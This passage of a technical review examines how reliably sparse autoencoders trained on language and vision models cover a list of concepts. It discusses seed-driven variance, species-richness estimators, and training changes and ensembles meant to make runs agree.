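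To isolate evaluation noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, a JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single evaluation of each can establish with 95% confidence is

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

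The $\sqrt 2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and the factor $t_{0.025,4} = 2.78$ allows for estimating $s$ from only five evaluations. If the standard deviation were known, the full multiplier would be $1.96\sqrt 2 = 2.77$ instead of $2.78\sqrt 2 = 3.93$.

A second experiment also varies the training seed. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which also learns to reconstruct its input from smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The variants differ only in how many nested widths each training step uses. With three seeds per variant and nine checkpoints per run, Chanin could split the variance of each score into parts due to the variant, the seed and the checkpoint.

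The table combines both experiments. Its last two columns come from the Matryoshka SAEs, and checkpoints account for the rest of the variance.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation, five evaluations | Minimum reliable difference | Variance due to variant | Variance due to training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 27% | 8% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 25% | 9% |
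| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 5% | 71% |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 9% | 64% |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 16% | 11% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 9% | 45% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 5% | 17% |

The last two tests switch latents off. One measures whether this stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and the other whether it worsens the classifier for one class but not those for related classes.

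Single-latent sparse probing is the test most like a presence rule, and 71% of its variance came from the training seed. That figure is imprecise because it rests on three seeds, and it is high partly because the SAE variants were so similar. The seed's share would be smaller among very different SAEs. In sae-probes, the share was 8%. Averaging over 113 tasks instead of 5 would cut independent seed effects by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$, which probably explains much of the drop. The individual tasks may vary just as much in both versions.

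On nine of the 34 scores that Chanin compared, each of the three training seeds gave a different best variant, so the winner of a comparison with one run per variant would have depended on the seed. These nine are single-latent sparse probing, sae-probes with 16 latents, one test of editing facts, and three settings each of spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Picking winners at random would give three different ones on about 13 of the 34 scores (38%), so nine is no more than chance would give.

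The minimum reliable difference in the table covers evaluation noise alone. If the scores of two SAEs differ by more than that, the two SAEs probably do differ, but retraining both might reverse the order. A comparison of training methods needs several runs of each, with $s$ measured between runs. For $S$ runs per method, the threshold becomes

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}.$$

This is about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five (Chanin's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula). In the 100-concept example, five runs per method could establish a difference of about 4.6 concepts.

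A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. For the 4,096 most common features, single-latent probing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoders matched the true directions. For rarer features, which the SAEs had little capacity to learn, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. But probing accuracy had a correlation of only 0.31 with the latents' F1 scores for the common features, so it is a poor substitute for coverage under an F1 rule.

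### Steady scores, different latents

Average probing scores can stay roughly level while the latents being probed change. In the BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, many more latents matched those of the reference SAE, trained on 500 million vectors, as training data increased, but single-latent probing accuracy showed no upward trend. With 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, accuracy was 0.732 after 5 million vectors, 0.787 after 25 million and 0.729 after 50 million, compared with 0.765 for the reference.

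Across the BatchTopK configurations, the reference scored slightly lower on average than the SAEs trained on less data, though the differences were at most borderline significant. ReLU SAEs benefited from more data. Their reference scored 0.018 higher than SAEs trained on the smallest budget and 0.016 higher than those trained on the middle one, and both differences were statistically significant. Its lead of 0.004 over SAEs trained on 50 million vectors was not significant.

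The fall from 0.787 to 0.729 is too large to be evaluation noise, judging by Chanin's results for a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width and layer. There the standard deviation was 0.004, which gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.016. Something in the training must have changed the score, but with one run at each budget, we can't tell whether it was the amount of data or chance variation between training runs.

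Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of training data to suit the purpose, and explicitly checking reproducibility whenever studying individual latents. A claim that a dictionary lacks a particular concept also needs this kind of check.

### What would further runs find?

After several runs, some listed concepts are still missing. We can count them, but we don't know how many would turn up in further runs. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey an area several times and want to know how many species they have overlooked.

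Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, review a simple estimator for this, called Chao2. It assumes that each species has its own fixed probability of turning up in a survey. If we replace surveys with training runs and species with concepts, this is the presence-probability model. Let $Q_1$ be the number of concepts that exactly one of $T$ runs found, and $Q_2$ the number that exactly two found. The estimated number of concepts still to be discovered is

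$$\hat Q_0 = \frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

If $Q_2$ is zero, $Q_1(Q_1-1)/2$ replaces the second fraction. Concepts that appear in most runs don't enter the formula, because they carry almost no information about the missing ones.

The formula comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big[\sum_c (1-p_c)^T\Big]\Big[\sum_c p_c^2(1-p_c)^{T-2}\Big] \ge \Big[\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{T-1}\Big]^2.$$

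The first sum is the expected number of concepts that no run finds. Up to known factors, the second is the expected number that exactly two runs find, and the third is the expected number that exactly one run finds. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the first sum, so Chao2 tends to underestimate. It is nearly unbiased if the concepts no run found are about as easy to find as those only one run found.

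No published study appears to have applied Chao2 to SAEs, so the 100-concept example can only illustrate how the estimator might behave. The table shows the estimates the formula gives for the expected counts.

| Runs | Found by at least one run | Found by exactly one | Found by exactly two | Chao2 prediction | Actually still to be found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
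| 10 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 93.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

After five runs, Chao2 predicts about 2 more concepts, but 12 are still missing. More than half of the concepts found exactly once have a presence probability of 0.5, while nearly all the missing ones have a probability of 0.05. By the fifteenth run, almost every concept with a probability of 0.5 has turned up many times. The concepts found only once or twice are then as hard to find as the missing ones, so the prediction is close to the number still missing.

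Chao2 may do worse on real lists. If some concepts had a presence probability of 0.05 and others 0.001, it would miss most of the second group even after 15 runs. The counts are also small, so the prediction is sensitive to small changes in them. With $Q_1 = 5$ after 15 runs, the prediction is 11.7 if $Q_2$ is 1 and 3.9 if $Q_2$ is 3.

The same weakness is known from other fields. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, by Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), tests related estimators based on counts of individuals instead of surveys. Methods based on species seen once often gave accurate lower bounds, but tended to underestimate the number of species when abundances differed greatly and the sample was small. *STADS* (2018), which applies Chao2 to software testing, describes Chao2 as a lower bound that is unbiased only if very rare species are about equally detectable.

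False detections, by contrast, raise the estimate. If a latent passes the presence rule by luck in one run, its concept counts towards $Q_1$. Two such concepts would raise the prediction after five runs from 2.4 to 3.9, although further runs might never find a real detector for either. Schmitz and Rahmann describe a similar problem in studies of microbes, where species seen once are often sequencing errors, and researchers commonly remove them before analysis.

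The Good–Turing estimate of how many new concepts the next run will find is $Q_1/T$. In the example, this gives $7.0/5 = 1.4$ after five runs, while the true expectation is 1.0. In *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) prove that the worst-case error of an estimator of this form shrinks at the best possible rate. Their result is for data in which each observation can show many features at once, as a training run does. The estimate is a reasonable guide to whether another run is worth doing, but a small value doesn't mean that the list is nearly complete. In the example, a sixth run is expected to add only one concept, although 12 are still missing.

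### What to report

A coverage report should give readers enough to separate the sources of error:

- **The list.** How the researchers chose the concepts, whether they looked at a dictionary first, and whether the list is complete or a sample.
- **The presence rule.** The activation threshold, the F1 cut-off and the number of positive test examples for each concept. The score of an untrained SAE belongs here too, because it can be high. In Chanin's tests, an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity as a trained one reached an accuracy of 0.744 in five-latent sparse probing, against 0.858 for the trained SAE.
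- **The runs.** How many there were, whether the seed changed the initial weights, the data order or both, and how many latents were alive in each.
- **The spread.** Coverage in every run, the standard deviation between runs, and the average number of concepts on which two runs disagree.
- **Evaluation noise.** The standard deviation over repeated evaluations of one fixed SAE.
- **Each concept.** Its best F1 in every run, and the number of runs that found it. For a concept that no run found, the report should give the upper bound on its presence probability.

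The per-concept scores require no extra work once the runs are done, and they let other researchers apply a different cut-off. If only one run is possible, its coverage figure applies only to the dictionary from that run, and the report can list missing concepts as "not found in this run".

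## Can training be changed so that runs agree?

Training dozens of SAEs to find out what one of them missed takes a lot of compute. Several groups have instead changed the training so that every run ends with much the same dictionary. Runs that agree may still all miss the same concepts, so the effect on coverage depends on how the training makes them agree.

### Directions built from data points

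An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of points taken from the data. With one direction per row, their dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are the reference points, and each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to one. The small correction $\Lambda$ lets a direction move a limited distance from its weighted average. Using every activation vector as a reference point would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues use the centres of 32,000 clusters. Training adjusts $W$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder but leaves $C$ fixed.

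On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs was 0.927 with the constraint, compared with 0.542 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Both kinds of SAE explained about 89% of the variance, so the constraint seemed to remove most of the disagreement with almost no loss in reconstruction.

### Agreement without convergence

The published method starts $W$ as the identity matrix, which places each direction exactly on one cluster centre, so runs that share the centres begin with identical decoders. Brzozowski and Chung tested whether the agreement between runs came from the constraint or from this shared start.

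They first gave the archetypal SAEs random starting decoders. The average distance (one minus the cosine) from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, compared with a final distance of 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, as mentioned earlier. The constraint therefore made the runs approach each other more slowly.

They then trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared start. The table shows the average distance between latents matched one-to-one and the fraction of variance explained.

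| Training | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, variance explained | Pythia 160M, distance | Pythia 160M, variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the shared start, ordinary TopK SAEs agreed more closely across runs than archetypal SAEs and reconstructed better. The archetypal constraint was therefore unnecessary for agreement, and in these tests it lowered agreement.

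The tests covered only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings. They acknowledge that longer training might change the ranking. Choi and colleagues wanted to include archetypal SAEs in a larger comparison but could not get stable results from them. The 0.927 is not evidence that independent runs arrive at the same dictionary, because the runs that produced it started with the same decoder.

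Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs are similar at the end of training, from stabilization, where the runs start apart and training brings them together. Stable runs may simply have started out similar, so only stabilization suggests that the data determine the dictionary.

Starting every run from the same decoder can make a coverage figure repeatable while hiding how much the figure depends on that decoder. Suppose training finds a concept from half of all possible starting decoders. A researcher who always uses the same one may find the concept in every run, or in none, and conclude that its presence probability is close to 1 or 0. The probability over all starting decoders is 0.5, but more runs from the same one would not show this.

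### A penalty on large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F^2\right).$$

In its language-model experiments, every decoder direction has length one, so the decoder term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. If a latent improves the reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on its encoder weights, those weights shrink to zero and the latent dies.

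The paper's experiments used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia 70M with three seeds. With the penalty, the share of live latents that reappeared under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ the penalty left only 1,699 latents alive. There were therefore roughly 600 shared latents with the penalty and at most 330 without it, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest.

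The baseline runs, trained without the penalty, also agreed unusually little. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 70M, with half as many latents and $k = 64$, and found that 64% of latents had such a counterpart in both other runs. The penalty may do less for SAEs that already agree reasonably well.

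The paper suggests that most of the benefit probably comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would probably learn similar features. It leaves that comparison to future work. It also cites a method by Martin-Linares and Ling that repeatedly retrains an SAE and keeps the most useful latents. That method ended with a core of 197 latents out of 65,000.

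This way of making runs agree is bad for coverage. According to the paper, the many dead latents limit uses that need comprehensive coverage. If the relation Templeton and colleagues found between live latents and concept frequency holds here, losing nine tenths of the live latents means that a concept has to be about ten times as common to have the same chance of being included. Many of the remaining live latents are also hard to interpret. Of 300 sampled from the penalised SAE, 115 received no valid explanation, while all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE received one.

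### Ordered latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the latents a fixed order and train every initial segment of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents and $p(\ell)$ is the weight of that segment. Matryoshka SAEs do the same for only a handful of segment lengths. The first latents take part in every term, so training pushes them towards the directions that matter most.

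Any gain in agreement from fixing the order of latents has to come from the pressure on early latents to learn particular directions. The order itself can't raise measured agreement, because researchers match latents across runs regardless of position.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem for data in which every input is a sparse, uniquely determined combination of true directions. It says that the best solution under the ordered loss recovers these directions exactly, from the most frequent to the least. This seems too strong. Suppose two perpendicular features with strengths $a$ and $b$ occur together, and tilt the first latent towards the second feature by a small angle $\theta$. The two latents can still reconstruct the input exactly, but the error of the first latent alone falls from $b^2$ to about

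$$b^2 - 2ab\,\theta.$$

On inputs with the first feature but not the second, the tilt raises the loss by only about $a^2\theta^2$. For a small enough $\theta$, this increase is smaller than the gain, so the loss is lower when the first latent mixes in some of the second feature.

The method nevertheless did well on synthetic data with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions and five directions active per input. Its latents had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true directions, compared with 0.48 for TopK, and agreement between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66. In this experiment Wang and colleagues also froze the latents one after another during training, which they did not do for language models.

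On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, ordering improved agreement only in the early part of the dictionary. Over the first 1,024 latents, runs of the ordered SAE agreed more than runs of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen segment lengths. By 2,048 latents the advantage had disappeared, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less than either Matryoshka variant. On Pythia 70M, the advantage over the same Matryoshka variant ended at about 128 latents. The seed probably matters most for rare concepts, which are likely to depend on the later latents, where ordering doesn't seem to help.

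Agreement between runs can also be misleading when they start from the same weights. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs for Pythia 70M from the same initial weights on two different text collections and found an overall agreement of 0.8, with the latents in almost identical order. They suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values.

### Groups with different firing rates

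Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each latent fires by adjusting its encoder bias during training, so that activations stay sparse and few latents die. The version for language models, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups and gives each group its own target frequency. This should reserve some latents for rare features, which an ordinary SAE tends to miss.

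Chen and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm recovers all the true features if the data follow their statistical model and meet certain conditions. The proof doesn't establish that real activations follow that model. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that the algorithm finds more consistent features than the methods they compared it with.

Brzozowski and Chung propose "aligned training", which forces the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal one. They report that it improves both agreement between runs and reconstruction. Cho and colleagues, as cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found more agreement when they trained SAEs on text generated by the language model under study.

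### Signed activations

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE (iSAE) allows negative activations and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. It also adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards meeting their condition for nearly unique codes.

On Pythia 160M, the average absolute cosine between matched latents was 0.813 for TopK, 0.873 with signed activations alone and 0.858 with signed activations and the penalty. A fourth version refines each code over five steps instead of computing it in one. Its agreement was 0.999 on synthetic data with independent directions but only 0.797 on Pythia, below ordinary TopK. Because it also had the lowest reconstruction error of the four on Pythia, Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the optimisation rather than to a lack of encoder capacity.

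### Replacing the encoder

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder entirely. They suspect that its inaccurate codes give the decoder a misleading training signal. In their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), each training step has four parts:

1. With the dictionary fixed, an iterative solver looks for the nonnegative code $z$ of each input that minimises $\tfrac12\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$.
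2. To undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, the method keeps the same active latents and recalculates their activations without it.
3. For each active latent, it finds the most similar latent that is active on the same input. If their cosine exceeds a set margin, it adds a penalty that pushes the two apart.
4. With the codes fixed, a gradient step updates the decoder and its bias, and the method rescales every direction to length one.

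Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision and two language models, at three widths and three sparsity levels. The seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, so shared initial weights can't explain the agreement between runs. ConSDL's average agreement was 0.84 for decoders, 17.6% above the average of the six SAE types, and 0.78 for activations, 35.9% above their average.

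ConSDL's gains are smaller against the best competitor on each measure, at 1.9% for decoder agreement and 13.3% for activation agreement. No competitor did well on both. MP-SAE, which picks active latents one at a time, nearly equalled ConSDL's decoder agreement, but its activations agreed much less across runs.

The parts of the method also show how an agreement score can mislead. The next table gives results for dictionaries of 12,288 latents, with about 128 active per input. A latent is usable if it is neither dead nor a near-copy of another latent.

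| Version | CLIP, decoder agreement | CLIP, usable latents | Pythia 160M, decoder agreement | Pythia 160M, usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 0.84 | 25% | 0.29 | 3% |
| Solver and recalculated activations | 0.85 | 55% | 0.84 | 74% |
| Solver and similarity penalty | 0.70 | 100% | 0.30 | 28% |
| Full method | 0.78 | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |

On CLIP, the solver alone produced latents that agreed more across runs than the full method's did, but three quarters of them were redundant. Several copies of one latent can all have matches in another run, but they detect no more concepts than one copy would. The full method's dictionary had almost no copies.

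ConSDL is slow because its solver has to run for every input. For dictionaries of this size on Pythia 160M, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 GPU, compared with 1.05 for TopK. Over the experiment's 500 million tokens, that is about 87 minutes instead of 9, not counting the time to run the language model. Applying the finished dictionary to new text took 22 times as long as with TopK. Choi and colleagues have not tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

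### Giving up reconstruction for stability

Replacing TopK with ReLU requires no new method, and it gave more stable latents in the earlier GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues. At the same width and similar sparsity, the ReLU SAE had about 13,300 stable latents and the TopK SAE about 8,600. However, the ReLU SAE left more than 1.5 times as much variance unexplained.

Fel and colleagues found almost the same trade-off on DINOv2. With ReLU, matched latents had a higher average cosine (0.710 instead of 0.542), but the dictionary explained less of the variance (83.9% instead of 89.5%). The trade-off did not appear in the CLIP dictionaries that Choi and colleagues compared at about 128 active latents, where ReLU scored 0.525 and TopK 0.558.

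Nobody has measured how this exchange of explained variance for stable latents affects coverage. The additional stable latents could detect more of the listed concepts in every run, though some may be copies, since Choi and colleagues found many near-duplicates in ReLU dictionaries. The lost variance could also contain listed concepts, and losing a rare one would barely change explained variance.

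### Does agreement mean that the latents are right?

If two runs give different accounts of a network's features, at least one of them must be wrong or incomplete. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a minimum requirement. A short calculation supports them. If a latent in each of two runs has a cosine of at least $c$ with the same true direction, where $c$ is positive, the cosine between the two latents is at least

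$$2c^2 - 1.$$

For $c = 0.95$ this is 0.81, so accurate runs have to agree. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two runs can share a latent that is far from any true direction.

In the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated strongly with true recovery (0.90 for decoder directions, as mentioned above, and 0.99 for activations). But the true directions were random and the features occurred independently, so runs that failed were unlikely to fail in the same way. Real features often occur together, which can lead every run to the same mistake. In absorption, for example, the distorted solution needs fewer active latents than the correct one, whatever the seed.

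In the synthetic data of Wang and colleagues, where some features are much more common than others, runs already share errors. TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true directions. Matryoshka SAEs with fixed segment lengths agreed less with one another (0.54) but were slightly closer to the true directions (0.50), so choosing between the two by agreement would have picked the less accurate one.

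Principal component analysis, a classical method, always returns the same directions for the same data. Yet when Fel and colleagues tested how well methods recover known objects from DINOv2's activations, principal component analysis scored 0.80, slightly below the TopK sparse autoencoder's 0.81.

Agreement between runs also doesn't distinguish concepts they all find from concepts they all miss. In the earlier list of 100 concepts, 25 had a presence probability of 0.5. If a new training method made every run find all 25, expected coverage would rise from about 70 to 83 concepts, and the expected number of disagreements between two runs would fall from about 20 to 7. If it instead made every run miss all 25, disagreements would also fall to 7, but coverage would drop to 58.

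### Tests on labelled concepts

Fel and colleagues come closest to testing a new training method on a list of concepts. They made twelve sets of collages, with each collage combining four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with one latent per object. For each object, they found the single latent and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.95 for the strict archetypal SAE and 0.81 for TopK.

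This is close to the presence rule, with accuracy in place of F1. However, accuracy overstates how well a latent detects an object when most images lack that object. If the objects are equally common, a latent that never fires has 56% accuracy with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

In a second test, Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries with the directions an image classifier uses for its classes. For the vision model ViT, with about 32,000 latents, the average cosine similarity between a class direction and its closest latent was 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.29 for TopK. The test compares directions and does not measure when latents fire. Part of the archetypal SAE's advantage may come from starting with cluster centres, since a centre can lie close to the average activation of a class. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether archetypal SAEs have benefits other than stability.

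Choi and colleagues used ordinary labelled image datasets. The table shows their results for CLIP with 12,288 latents. The last two columns give the average area under the precision-recall curve for the most useful latent and for the five most useful. This detection score has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Decoder agreement | Activation agreement | Best latent | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
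| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Except for iSAE, methods whose decoders agree more across runs tend to have better single-latent detectors. iSAE agrees more than TopK on both measures, but its best latent scores only about half as high as TopK's. With five latents it nearly catches up, so the information is mostly there but spread across several latents. This may be because iSAE's activations are signed, so one latent can represent different concepts when positive and when negative. Under a rule that counts a concept as present only if a single latent detects it, iSAE would then appear to lose much of its coverage, even though its runs agree more.

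On language models, the differences in detection largely disappear, as the earlier comparison of ConSDL with TopK showed. Nelson and colleagues also found little difference on Pythia 160M, where average probing accuracy was 0.907 for iSAE and 0.909 for TopK.

All these results are averages over concepts. To show that a new method makes coverage more reliable, researchers would have to train several SAEs with the method and several ordinary ones, each from an independent seed, and report how many SAEs of each kind found each concept on the list.

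## Do ensembles and consensus dictionaries stabilize coverage?

Researchers can also leave the training method alone and combine several ordinary runs. An ensemble keeps all the latents of all the runs, while a consensus dictionary keeps only latents that several runs agree on. In the presence-probability model, an ensemble of five runs finds more concepts than a single run and varies less, but it also produces more false matches. A consensus dictionary should vary little too, but it tends to leave out rare concepts. Experiments support parts of this picture. However, nobody appears to have built several ensembles or consensus dictionaries from separate runs and counted the listed concepts in each. (Averaging the coverage figures of several runs only improves the estimate of what one run finds.)

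### Averaging outputs joins the dictionaries

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine SAEs in two ways. In the first, naive bagging, they train $J$ SAEs on the same data from different initial weights and average the reconstructions. Classical bagging also gives each model its own random resample of the data. They skip this step because they want to isolate the effect of the initial weights and because resampling up to billions of activations is impractical. Their bagged ensembles therefore don't capture variation from data order.

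Averaging the outputs gives the same result as putting all the latents into one dictionary:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}z^{(j)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\right) = \left[\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(1)}\;\cdots\;W_{\text{dec}}^{(J)}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} z^{(1)}/J\\ \vdots\\ z^{(J)}/J\end{bmatrix} + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}.$$

The right-hand side is the decoder of a single SAE with $Jm$ latents. Each latent keeps its direction and fires on the same inputs as before, with its activation divided by $J$. The presence rule compares a latent's activation with a fraction of its own maximum, so dividing by $J$ does not change the result. A bagged ensemble therefore contains a concept exactly when at least one of its members does. It is also less sparse than its members, since eight TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ have 512 active latents on each input.

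Averaging improves reconstruction because errors that differ between seeds partly cancel. If $B$ is the error that all seeds share and $V$ the average error that varies with the seed, an ensemble of $J$ runs has an expected error of

$$B + \frac{V}{J}.$$

Gadgil and colleagues report the error for one SAE and for eight, which is enough to calculate how much of the error comes from the seed and how much doesn't. The seed accounts for about 18% of a single SAE's error on GELU-1L (a one-layer language model), 29% on Pythia 160M and 77% on Gemma 2 2B. These figures don't isolate the effect of the language model, because each model had a different type of SAE.

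### Boosting

Two runs share many latents, so bagging fills the ensemble with near-copies. Boosting tries to avoid this by training the SAEs one after another, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct:

$$r_1 = x, \qquad r_{j+1} = r_j - g_j(r_j).$$

Here $g_j$ is the $j$-th SAE and $r_j$ is the residual it receives as input. The ensemble's reconstruction is the sum of the SAEs' outputs, so this too amounts to joining the dictionaries.

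The later SAEs tend to learn more specific latents. On Pythia 160M, according to automatic explanations, one latent from the first SAE responds to words associated with programming, and one from the last responds to terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

Whether boosting finds a missing concept should depend on why the first SAE missed it. If the first SAE didn't reconstruct the concept at all, it remains in the residual and a later SAE can learn it. But if the first SAE reconstructed it with a combination of latents, little of it is left in the residual, and later SAEs are unlikely to learn a separate latent for it. The concept would then still count as missing under a single-latent rule, however many SAEs one added.

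### Eight SAEs compared with one larger SAE

An ensemble of eight SAEs has eight times as many latents as one SAE, so any advantage could come from its size alone. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a larger SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble. They repeated the whole experiment five times. They used ReLU SAEs for GELU-1L, TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

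| Model | Measure | One SAE | Larger SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Explained variance | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia 160M | Explained variance | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Pythia 160M | Stability | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
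| Gemma 2 2B | Stability | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting reconstructs best on all three models. Bagging has the highest stability scores, but this doesn't mean its latents are more reproducible. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match anywhere in the four other repeats, which contain four dictionaries for a single SAE and 32 for a bagged ensemble. The latents in a bagged ensemble are ordinary SAE latents, so its higher score on Gemma (0.633, versus 0.581 for a single SAE) comes only from having more candidates to match.

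The larger SAE had as many candidates as the ensembles and still scored far lower. On Pythia 160M it scored 0.204, close to the 0.17 to 0.19 that random directions would give with any plausible number of candidates. One reason may be that Gadgil and colleagues matched its sparsity to that of the boosted ensemble, which has many more active latents per input than a single SAE. Lim and colleagues found that agreement between TopK SAEs trained with different seeds can collapse when $k$ is very large. A larger SAE with fewer active latents might have scored higher.

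The concept detection test comes closer to measuring coverage. For each task, Gadgil and colleagues picked the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, trained a classifier on that latent and measured its accuracy on held-out texts. The four tasks were to identify a programming language, a news topic, a European language and the sentiment of a review. The table shows the average accuracy across them.

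| Model | One SAE | Larger SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.746 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.820 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.829 | 0.801 |

Bagging did best on each model, though its lead on Pythia 70M is within the noise. Boosting reconstructs far better than bagging, but a single latent from a boosted ensemble detects these concepts less well, perhaps because the concepts are broad and boosting's later latents are specific.

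The spread between the five repeats is the most direct evidence on whether ensembles stabilize detection. On Gemma, bagging shrank the 95% interval from ±0.023 with one SAE to ±0.005 for the programming-language task, and from ±0.047 to ±0.008 for European languages. The intervals for the same two tasks shrank similarly on Pythia 160M. With only five repeats, a change of less than about threefold could be chance. The other eight intervals changed by no more than that, and some widened. So bagging made detection steadier in four of twelve cases, with no clear effect in the rest. Results from four broad tasks are also weak evidence about a long list of rarer concepts.

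### Copies and cost

Near-copies don't inflate coverage, because a concept counts once however many latents detect it. They are a problem when researchers use several latents together. With the five best latents per task on Pythia 70M, a single SAE reached an average accuracy of 0.835, boosting 0.839 and bagging only 0.788. The five best latents in the bagged ensemble are probably near-copies of one another, so using all five adds little over using one.

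Removing a concept is even harder. Bagging lowered the score for targeted probe perturbation, which involves switching latents off, from 0.264 to 0.016 on Pythia 160M and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma, presumably because other copies of the concept remain active. To switch off a dangerous concept in a bagged ensemble, a researcher would have to find all its copies.

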